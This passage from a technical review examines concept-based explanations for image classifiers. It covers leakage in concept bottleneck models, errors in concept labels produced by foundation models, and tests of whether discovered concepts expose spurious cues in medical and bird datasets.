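The choice of images matters as well as the seed. Ramaswamy and colleagues described the units of one network using two collections of labelled photographs, and 69 of the 123 units received very different concepts from the two collections. Only seven of those 69 units responded strongly to both concepts.

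Users might also rerun an unstable method until they get concepts they like, as *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (2021) warns. The paper's own consistency check used only the best four of ten runs.

Stability and faithfulness don't guarantee each other. Sparse autoencoders had the lowest error in Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark but performed poorly in the seed test. Different sets of concepts may reproduce a network's predictions about equally well, as NMF's lack of a unique solution suggests. If so, users should treat any one set as a possible description of the network rather than a list of the concepts it uses.

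### Testing the methods on redrawn birds

FunnyBirds already provides most of what researchers need to choose between the methods. They could run ACE, ICE, CRAFT, MCD, HU-MCD and ConEx on the same network, without giving any method information about the parts. They could then match each discovered concept to the part it overlaps most, and compare the concept's importance with the change in the logit when the image is rendered without that part. Repeating the test with several seeds and including a random ranking would show which differences are larger than chance.

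A second test on ordinary photographs would need the same masks for all methods, curves plotted by pixel count, and a random order for each method's regions. We could trust the published scores of HU-MCD and ConEx more if they led in both tests. If they led only when parts of a photograph were masked, their scores would mostly reflect how well the methods suit the masks.

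## Do concept labels mean what they say?

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the concept scores determine the prediction, so a deletion test isn't necessary to show that they matter. But the scores explain the prediction only if their names are accurate, so a score called "red beak" must measure red beaks. That score may also carry other information about the class, which is called leakage, or it may reproduce errors in the concept labels used to train it.

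### How a score can reveal the class

Suppose a model classifies birds with a single score for "red beak". A blackbird's orange beak looks more like a red one than a crow's black beak does, so blackbirds score about 0.20 and crows about 0.05. Both scores mean "no red beak", but a final layer with a cut-off at 0.1 can use them to tell the two species apart, unless both are rounded to 0.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns this into a definition. Leakage is what the unrounded ("soft") scores $\hat{c}$ reveal about the label $y$ beyond what the yes-or-no ("hard") concepts $c$ reveal:

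$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c).$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label. With equal numbers of blackbirds and crows, the hard concept leaves one bit of uncertainty and the soft score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage in the knee X-ray models of Koh and colleagues. They jointly trained models with only one concept each and compared them with models given the concept's true value. Models given the true value predicted the arthritis grade with an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models, which predicted the grade from their own score for the concept, had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. The scores must therefore have held information about the grade that the named concept did not.

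Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps for single concepts in the bird models. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs. They acknowledge that saliency methods may be ill-suited to this. Another possible explanation is that every bird of a species was labelled with the same attributes in the training data, so a model could infer the wing pattern from any part that identified the species.

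Joint training pushes the first half of the model to pass on anything that helps predict the label. Sequential training removes this pressure by fixing the concept scores first. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that the scores still leak information beyond the concepts they are named after. Their model predicted whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from two scores, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s. Since neither concept was present in any image, accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The "is a 4" score depends on how closely a digit resembles a 4, which differs between, say, a 9 and a 0.

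Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. In another test, the label was "yes" if at least two of three concepts were present, but the bottleneck had scores for only two. A network given the true values of those two had a 0.875 chance of ranking a "yes" case above a "no" case. For the jointly trained bottleneck, the chance was 0.999. Its two scores also contained information about the third concept, and adding an extra, unnamed score did not reliably remove it from them.

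Using hard (yes-or-no) concept values instead of soft scores can reduce leakage, but doesn't always eliminate it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used deliberately uninformative concepts and found that accuracy was high with soft scores but close to 50% with hard values. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a large number of hard concepts can still leak. They created meaningless concepts, each recording whether a random weighted sum of an image's pixels fell below a cut-off. With 100 of these, a model distinguished odd from even digits with 78% accuracy using hard values and 92% using soft scores.

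Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the problem to the training objective, which rewards a score for predicting its concept but does not stop it from encoding other information. They add a penalty for encoding information unrelated to the concept.

### Random concepts as a control

Mahinpei and colleagues' meaningless concepts suggest a simple check for any bottleneck, which is to compare its accuracy with real and random concepts. If the accuracy is similar, it is no evidence that the real concepts mean anything. Many recent models fail this check. Besides the random strings of letters described earlier, Tapli and colleagues used terms from Roman law as the concepts in a linear CBM, which still classified more than 85% of the images correctly. They want comparisons between relevant and irrelevant concepts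 to become standard practice.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove how many random concepts are enough. Suppose a network produces $d$ activations, and each of $k$ concepts is a random weighted sum of them. A linear layer on top of the concepts tries to reproduce a classifier that applies the weights $w$ directly to the activations. Its expected squared error is at most

$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d,$$

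and zero for $k \ge d$. The factor $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. With 512 activations, 256 random concepts halve the limit on the error, and 512 reproduce the classifier exactly.

To address this, they limit how many concepts a prediction may use. They count the concepts with a non-zero weight for each class, average the counts over all classes, and compare models at an average of five. The table shows accuracy under this limit.

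| Dataset and network | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| 200 bird species, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| 200 bird species, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The limit works well in most rows, but in the last one random concepts beat the label-free CBM by 15 points and score within seven points of VLG-CBM. The ResNet-18 had already been trained on these birds, so its activations probably separated the species well enough that five of 512 random combinations were often enough to tell them apart.

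Limiting the number of concepts during training also explains predictions more faithfully than showing users only the top five afterwards. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class from an ordinary label-free CBM, 49% of its predictions for birds changed, compared with 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which they had trained under the limit.

VLG-CBM can learn concept scores that partly encode an image's class. A language model lists concepts for each class, and the detector Grounding DINO labels each training image by searching only for the concepts on its class's list. Suppose "long beak" is on the list for pelicans but not for herons. Every heron is then labeled "no long beak" despite its long beak, and the model learns a score that partly means "pelican". Limiting the number of concepts cannot fix this, because one such concept can identify a class, so a model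 could pass the five-concept test with misnamed scores. The correction step in CB-LLM for text has the same flaw.

### How often borrowed labels are wrong

Label-free bottlenecks and their successors learn from another model's labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares such labels with human ones on three datasets: computer-drawn shapes, celebrity portraits and birds. The labels come from CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA, a language model that can answer questions about images. In the table, precision is the share of a model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the human labels that the model finds, both averaged over the concepts.

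| Source of labels | Shapes: precision, recall | Portraits: precision, recall | Birds: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The labels were worst for the simple shapes, although the concepts were only basic ones such as colour and shape. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawings look too unlike the images these models were trained on. By comparison, Grounding DINO did surprisingly well on birds. If the model searched only for attributes on each species' own list, as in VLG-CBM, much of its precision would come from the list, because the human labels also describe the species rather than the individual bird.

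The models often made correct predictions from wrong concepts, so checking only the predictions would not have revealed the wrong concepts. On the shapes, where the task was to detect a red pill, the label-free CBM scored 0.96 out of 1 for its predictions, although most of the CLIP labels it had learned from were wrong. On the portraits, where the models predicted the recorded gender, every bottleneck scored at least 0.95, including those with poor concepts.

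Debole and colleagues also measured leakage on a scale from 0 to 1. They ordered the concepts from least to most related to the label, added them one at a time, and tested at each step how much better the learned scores predicted the label than the true concepts did. On the portraits, leakage was 0.41 for a CBM with human labels, 0.53 for the label-free CBM and 0.92 for VLG-CBM, so human labels reduced leakage but did not remove it.

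On birds, leakage was close to zero for all the models with borrowed labels. This is weak evidence that their concepts mean what they say, because the species-level human labels together identify the species almost perfectly, and learned scores have little chance of predicting species better. The label-free CBM got most species right on this dataset even though its concepts matched the human labels badly.

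### Adding a few human labels

The same group proposes a compromise in *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026). People label a few hundred images, and a model called VH-CBM spreads those labels to the rest. VH-CBM places every image in the embedding space of CLIP or of DINO, a network that learned from images without labels. For each concept, a statistical method called a Gaussian process estimates a new image's score from the labelled images around it, giving closer ones more weight. The estimate is less certain where there are no labelled images nearby. The model can then select the concepts it is least certain about for people to label.

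The table gives F1 scores for how well the concepts matched human labels, with 340 labelled images. The last column is for an ordinary CBM trained with human labels for every image.

| Dataset | VLG-CBM | VH-CBM with CLIP | VH-CBM with DINO | CBM, all images labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Portraits | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
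| Birds | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

For the shapes, 340 images are less than 1% of the training set, so a small amount of human work removed most of the errors. The scores are also well calibrated, so a concept with a score of 0.8 is present about 80% of the time. The calibration error was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 or more for the bottlenecks that used borrowed labels.

This is the best result so far for the accuracy of concept labels, but it does not rule out leakage. The final layer still takes soft scores as input, and the experiments measured accuracy, calibration and how much the concepts overlap, but not leakage. On the portraits, the concepts overlapped much more than in the fully labelled CBM.

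### A guarantee on uncertain labels

Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the borrowed labels but add a mathematical guarantee that three average losses stay below limits set by the user. Grounding DINO gives each concept it finds a confidence value, and their method accepts the labels whose values are above a cut-off, which it chooses using images held back from training. The first loss is low if the accepted concepts resemble the image more than the concepts of other classes do, the second if they represent everything on the class's list, and the third if they differ from one another. The guarantee holds for new images of the same kind as those held back, whatever their distribution.

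In the experiments, all three losses stayed within their limits. On birds, accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 74.4% for VLG-CBM, and accuracy on the worst species rose from 20% to 25%.

The guarantee does not cover the errors that matter most here, because all three losses are computed from similarities between embeddings, not from human judgements. Accepting another concept can never raise these losses, even if the concept is absent from the image. For example, adding the label "yellow eyes" to a bird with dark eyes would leave every loss the same or lower. The method therefore meets a stricter limit by accepting more labels, including less certain ones. Li and Huai could have checked their bird labels against the human ones, but they report no such comparison.

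### Predicting from a caption

*Caption Bottleneck Models* replaces the list of scores with ordinary sentences. Qwen3-VL writes several captions for each photograph, covering features like colour, shape and markings. A filter replaces the names of classes and broader groups with a neutral phrase such as "the object". The text network RoBERTa then predicts the class from the captions alone, and an algorithm finds the phrases whose removal lowers the logit of the correct class and uses them as the concepts. The method reached 76.9% accuracy on birds and 73.9% on ImageNet.

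The paper calls this design "leakage-free by construction", and it does prevent two kinds of leakage. The classifier never receives a soft score, so it can't use the difference between 0.05 and 0.20. The captioning model is frozen, so training can't add hidden hints about the class to its sentences.

Class information can still leak in a third way, because the captioning model may recognise the bird before describing it. For a cardinal with its head turned away, it may write "a thick red beak" because cardinals have one. The filter would not remove the phrase, since it contains no name, and the classifier would correctly predict "cardinal" from a beak that isn't visible in the photograph. The phrase would then reveal the class, as a leaky score does. Mahinpei and colleagues' result with 100 yes-or-no concepts shows that discrete information can also leak, and several captions can hold far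 more of it.

The experiments do not test whether the captions are true of the photographs. In the closest one, the researchers added the top phrase for the correct class to the captions of images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points, which confirms that the classifier responds to the phrases. But the researchers chose each phrase using the correct answer, and added it whether or not the photograph showed the feature. Comparing the captions with the photographs would be a better test. Until someone does this, the claim holds only for leakage through soft scores.

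### Outlines for misleading prompts

Bottlenecks such as SEG-MIL-CBM, and post hoc methods such as ConEx, depend on segmentation models to find the region that a phrase describes. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tested whether such models refuse a phrase that does not apply. Their benchmark, CAFE, has 2,146 edited photographs, each with a correct prompt and a misleading one. The edits are of three kinds:

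- Surface: a suitcase has a giraffe's pattern, and the misleading prompt is "giraffe".
- Surroundings: a teddy bear sits in the snow, and the misleading prompt is "polar bear".
- Material: a cloud has the shape of an aeroplane, and the misleading prompt is "real airplane".

The table shows how often each system outlined something in response to the misleading prompt. Grounded SAM 2 is a newer system related to the one in ConEx. In the last row, the language model GPT-5.5 uses SAM 3 as a tool and checks its results.

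| System | Surface | Surroundings | Material | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 94.5% |
| SAM 3 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| SAM 3 with GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 12.0% | 29.2% | 13.5% |

Grounded SAM 2 almost always produced an outline, so an outline from it is very weak evidence that the named thing is there. SAM 3 is much better, apparently because it estimates separately whether the phrase applies at all. The language model more than halved the errors about material but added some about surroundings.

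These rates don't predict how often the systems fail on ordinary photographs, since Liang and colleagues designed every image to mislead. The prompts also name whole objects or materials, while concepts are often parts, such as a beak. But errors like these would damage an explanation. In nearly all of SAM 3's errors, the outline fitted the edited object well, so a user who judged the label by that fit would have trusted it.

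### Can people correct the labels?

Defenders of concept bottlenecks can reply that a label need not be perfect if people can check and correct it. An ordinary network has no concept labels to check. The 2026 results support this reply, because VH-CBM's concepts kept improving as people labelled more images, and its calibrated scores show where another label would help most. Bogani and colleagues' study of sparrows showed that users can find errors too.

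Even leakage can be useful to a developer. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing a model's accuracy with soft and with hard concepts. If accuracy is much higher with soft concepts, the list of concepts is probably irrelevant or incomplete, and an expert can look for what is missing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) goes further, as its title indicates. Debole and colleagues mention evidence that leakage can improve a model's response to corrections in some settings.

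The reply is convincing for wrong labels but much weaker for leakage. In the example with blackbirds and crows, a person checking the "red beak" scores would find nothing to correct, since 0.20 and 0.05 both correctly mean "no". Changing both to 0 would make the concept exact but leave the model unable to tell the birds apart. Checking also takes time, and nobody will inspect thousands of concepts on every image, so in practice the reply applies only to short lists of concepts or to models that can flag doubtful scores.

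### Recolouring the beak

Researchers could settle much of this by editing one feature of a photograph at a time, such as the colour of a beak, and recording every concept score before and after. If the labels are accurate, the score for "red beak" should change and the others should stay almost the same. Editing everything except the beak should leave the "red beak" score almost unchanged. For Caption Bottleneck Models, the caption should mention the new colour even if no such bird exists. CAFE shows that image-editing software can now produce such pictures, although only 4.4% of its generated edits were kept.

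The same study should include people's labels for each photograph, not just for each species, and should report accuracy with soft scores, hard scores and an equally long list of random concepts. No study has yet run these tests together on VLG-CBM, VH-CBM and Caption Bottleneck Models. If a model passed the editing test and lost little accuracy with hard scores, users would have good reason to trust its labels. If random concepts worked as well as the real ones, users would have no reason to believe the labels, however accurate the predictions were.

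## Do discovered concepts reveal unsuspected faults?

Accurate labels don't help an auditor if the fault is missing from the list of concepts or if nobody recognises it as a fault. In a well-known example, a network meant to detect collapsed lungs may instead learn to detect the chest drains doctors use to treat them. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who found that one network scored 0.94 on X-rays with a drain (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and 0.77 on those without, which include X-rays of patients who still need a diagnosis.

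Someone who suspects drains can test for them with TCAV. Automatic discovery is supposed to help people who have never thought of drains.

### What would count as success

A discovery method reveals an unsuspected fault if a person who doesn't know about the fault finds it from the explanation. The person can miss the fault even if the method finds the right concept, because they may overlook the concept or consider it reasonable. The test also has to include models without faults, since someone who distrusts every model would reject all the faulty ones too.

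Few published examples meet this standard. The basketball jersey example from ACE, for instance, may have surprised the researchers, but they chose it themselves and did not test whether other people would have noticed the problem.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then added the same cue to images that a network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class with the cue, they counted the network as faulty. They counted a network as healthy only if fewer than 10% of its predictions switched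 for each cue.

When the researchers tested for each planted cue directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. They also simulated a user who doesn't know about the cue and tests only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist. The TCAV scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between healthy and faulty networks, so the user could not have used them to discover the fault.

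In a second experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some were told about possible misleading cues. The table shows the median ratings. SmoothGrad is a saliency method, and influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction.

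| Explanation | Not told: healthy | Not told: faulty | Told: healthy | Told: faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led people to reject the faulty model unless they had been warned about the cues, and that even then only TCAV did. The median ratings suggest a slightly less negative conclusion, because TCAV users rated the faulty model one point lower than the healthy one whether or not they had been warned. The warning seems to have made them stricter towards both models. However, a rating of 3 is neutral and does not show that anyone found the fault. One-point differences are also weak evidence, because people who were warned but saw no explanations rated the faulty model one point higher than the healthy one.

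The participants did not test any method that discovers concepts. Adebayo and colleagues call such methods promising, but they found that ACE's segmentation step often failed to isolate the cues. It separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

ACE would probably have discarded the tag as well. At a rate of 25%, 50 photographs would contain about 13 tags. Even if all three segmentation settings found each tag and ACE kept every copy, the cluster would have 39 segments, which is below ACE's minimum for a cluster found in so few photographs. ACE could keep the tag only if its cluster also contained other things, which would make the tag harder to recognise.

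*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some post hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown faults. It measures how explanations of faulty models differ from those of healthy ones. A difference shows that the explanations contain some sign of the fault, but an auditor usually has only one model and so can't make the comparison.

The husky-and-wolf test used by Colin and colleagues is more encouraging. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that people would predict the biased classifier's outputs poorly if they relied only on what they already knew about the animals. Some explanations improved their predictions, so people must have learned something about the bias. But the test had only two classes and one prominent cue, and nobody had to judge whether the classifier was faulty.

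### Faults that people see and accept

People may not be bothered by a fault even when they can see it. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 participants the decisions of a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The explanation was five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original, this suggested that the AI was using the background, which was irrelevant to the danger.

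An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images. They still rated the AI about the same when the background stayed constant (55.0 out of 100) as when it varied (53.6). Forty people showed no clear preference, 14 preferred a constant background and only five preferred a varied one. Participants did respond to the person's distance from the tracks, rating the AI 60.1 when that distance stayed constant and 48.5 when it varied.

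The fault was harder to see here than in many concept-based explanations because people had to notice a repeated background in five complete scenes. A crop showing only the background might have worked better. Müller and Klausing note that people did detect faults in earlier studies, but that those faults were usually easy to isolate, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

### How ConceptScope sorts concepts

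One way to help people is to mark the suspicious concepts for them. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, do this for image datasets. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs, and GPT-4o describes each concept it finds. For every class, ConceptScope then sorts the concepts into three types:

- Target: the concept is needed to recognise the class, like the shell of a sea turtle.
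- Context: it appears with the class but isn't needed, like the sea.
- Bias: it is a context concept that appears unusually often or strongly in the class. About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on a beach, and only 15% are underwater.

To separate target from context, ConceptScope hides the concept's region, then shows that region alone. It measures how well each version matches the class name, using CLIP's similarity score $P$. The alignment score of concept $c$ averages two ratios:

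$$A(c) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P(\text{whole image})}{P(\text{image without } c)} + \frac{P(\text{only } c)}{P(\text{whole image})}\right).$$

Suppose a classifier gives a turtle photograph a score of 0.30, which falls to 0.20 when the shell is hidden and to 0.27 when only the shell is visible. Dividing the original score by the score without the shell gives 1.5, and dividing the shell-only score by the original gives 0.9. The shell's alignment score is the average of these ratios, 1.2. If hiding the beach changes nothing and the beach alone scores 0.15, the beach's alignment score is 0.75. ConceptScope averages each ratio over all images of the class and treats concepts that score well above the class's average as targets. It counts a context concept as a bias if the concept's average activation is at least one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts.

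This procedure depends on CLIP's own associations. If CLIP strongly associates beaches with sea turtles, ConceptScope may classify the beach as a target concept and leave the bias off its list. Hiding regions also creates the unnatural images that make deletion tests unreliable.

### Checks against known biases

Choi and Lim tested ConceptScope on datasets with known biases. For each bias concept, they retrieved the ten test images with the highest activation and measured what share showed the known attribute. ConceptScope scored 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA, but so did two earlier methods. On NICO++, where the strength of the bias can vary, it scored 73–74%, compared with 60–67% for the best earlier method.

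These results show that ConceptScope can find biases that researchers have already labelled, but not how many harmless concepts it also flags. The threshold is relative to the other context concepts, so nearly every class will have at least one concept above it, even in a well-balanced dataset. On datasets without bias labels, ConceptScope flagged an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class. At that rate, someone checking 1,000 classes would have about 2,450 associations to review.

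Choi and Lim also report biases that nobody had labelled, including necklaces on mannequins and East Asian settings for "bridegroom". They chose these examples themselves and did not test whether other people would find the same biases in ConceptScope's output.

An association in a dataset does not necessarily cause a fault in a model trained on it. To test the connection, Choi and Lim divided ImageNet's test images by how strongly the target and bias concepts were present. Across 34 networks, accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong and lower when only the target was strong. This suggests that the networks benefit from the bias concepts, although objects in unusual settings may also be harder to recognise for other reasons.

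### Corrections after a concept was found

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) comes closer to finding an unsuspected fault in a model. SemanticLens uses a model like CLIP to match a network's units to a list of concepts. Some units important for the class "ox" matched nothing on the list. The researchers inspected them and found that the units responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. They then generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of them. The test confirms that the concepts affect predictions, but the researchers chose the class and interpreted the units themselves.

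Researchers also used SemanticLens to correct a network that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The network used red skin and plasters as evidence against melanoma, and rulers slightly more as evidence for it than against it. In this case, the researchers had listed these cues in advance, based on earlier studies. They tried two corrections: removing 40 of the 512 units in one layer, and retraining the network with artefacts pasted onto random images. Accuracy on melanomas without artefacts rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

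Even with the units removed, adding a red tint to harmless lesions lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts. Removing the units identified for a concept is therefore not enough to remove its influence, perhaps because other units carry the same information.

*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) trained a vision-language model to write descriptions that distinguish each image from others. Without any hint about artefacts, the model produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" for skin photographs. These coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions, so a classifier may treat them as a sign that a lesion is harmless. The paper measured the effect directly on the affected skin images.

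Xiang and colleagues removed training images with these concepts and retrained the last layer of the classifier. Their filter found 83.4% of the images with patches, and 95.5% of the images it flagged had one. They then pasted patches onto images of malignant lesions that the classifier had previously recognised. Retraining reduced the error rate on these images from 74.9% to 59.9%, but the classifier still missed most of the cancers. Earlier studies had described the patches, and Xiang and colleagues used patch labels to decide which concepts to filter. The experiment therefore shows that a discovered concept can help correct a known fault, but it does not show that one can reveal an unknown fault.

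In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) studied skin lesions, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. They looked for units that a network uses in an unusual way and showed them on a map for people to inspect. The map for melanoma revealed rulers and a bluish tint. On other data, a planted timestamp and static noise did not clearly stand out, because a cue that dominates the predictions is not unusual. Other techniques did detect these cues, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which technique to trust.

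For the faults that Pahde and colleagues had planted, every correction they tried improved a ResNet-50's accuracy on images with the artefact. They acknowledge that experts still have to decide whether an unusual concept is a fault or a valid but rare medical sign. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe a chest X-ray experiment in which they automatically selected misleading concepts from a sparse autoencoder and raised accuracy on the worst-affected group to its ceiling, though they had deliberately confounded the data.

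For text, *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests whether removing units linked to gender can improve a classifier that predicts people's professions from biographies. It selects the units with a second classifier trained to recognise gender, so someone must already suspect that gender is the problem.

### Shortlists without a named fault

According to *EXPOSE* (2026), experts in pathology often still have to choose by hand which sparse features to change. Several methods from 2026 are meant to automate this choice. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier's mistakes to rank concepts. If the classifier fails to recognize a water bird on land, for example, the gradient that would correct the mistake may increase the concept "water". Concepts that often behave this way rank highest. The method needs class labels but no labels for the bias.

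It also needs enough mistakes that reveal the fault. Choi and Lim object to earlier methods based on errors because, if every test photograph shows a water bird on water, the classifier may make no mistakes that expose the fault. A hospital that tests a model only on its own X-rays could have the same problem.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for concepts that a model relies on but that rarely appear with the class in unbiased data. Unlike ConceptScope's definition, this one directly includes the model's behaviour, but it requires unbiased data, which an auditor may not have.

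*SPELUNKA* (2026) searches for unexpected associations in vision-language models. For the concept "person" in one dataset, the associations it found included "smiling", "young girl" and "white shirt". A classifier using the discovered features could predict which images the model would rank in the top 5% for a concept, with an average score of 0.93 out of 1. This is good evidence that the features are related to the ranking, but a person must still decide which associations are harmful.

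### A blind audit of breast scans

*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) provides datasets suited to a blind test. After analysing more than 100 features of breast MRI scans and patients, the researchers built datasets in which the diagnosis is associated with either the scanner's magnetic field strength or image orientation, as well as datasets without these associations. Field strength would be a hard test for methods such as ACE, because it affects the whole image and no segment can isolate it.

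One team could train healthy and faulty networks on these data. Auditors who had not seen the datasets' descriptions could then each examine one network and write down any fault they found. Some would use discovered concepts, while a control group would see only example scans and predictions. If 20% of the control group and 50% of the concept group named the fault, a study with about 40 people per group examining faulty networks would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Similar groups would have to examine healthy networks to measure false alarms.

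Engineers would then try to correct each network using only the auditor's report, and the first team would measure accuracy on scans where the misleading association no longer holds. The practitioners who edited post-hoc concept bottlenecks did something similar, but a person can easily question why "cat" appears in an explanation of a keyboard. Field strength has no equally obvious name or picture, so a correct report about it would be much stronger evidence that discovery works.
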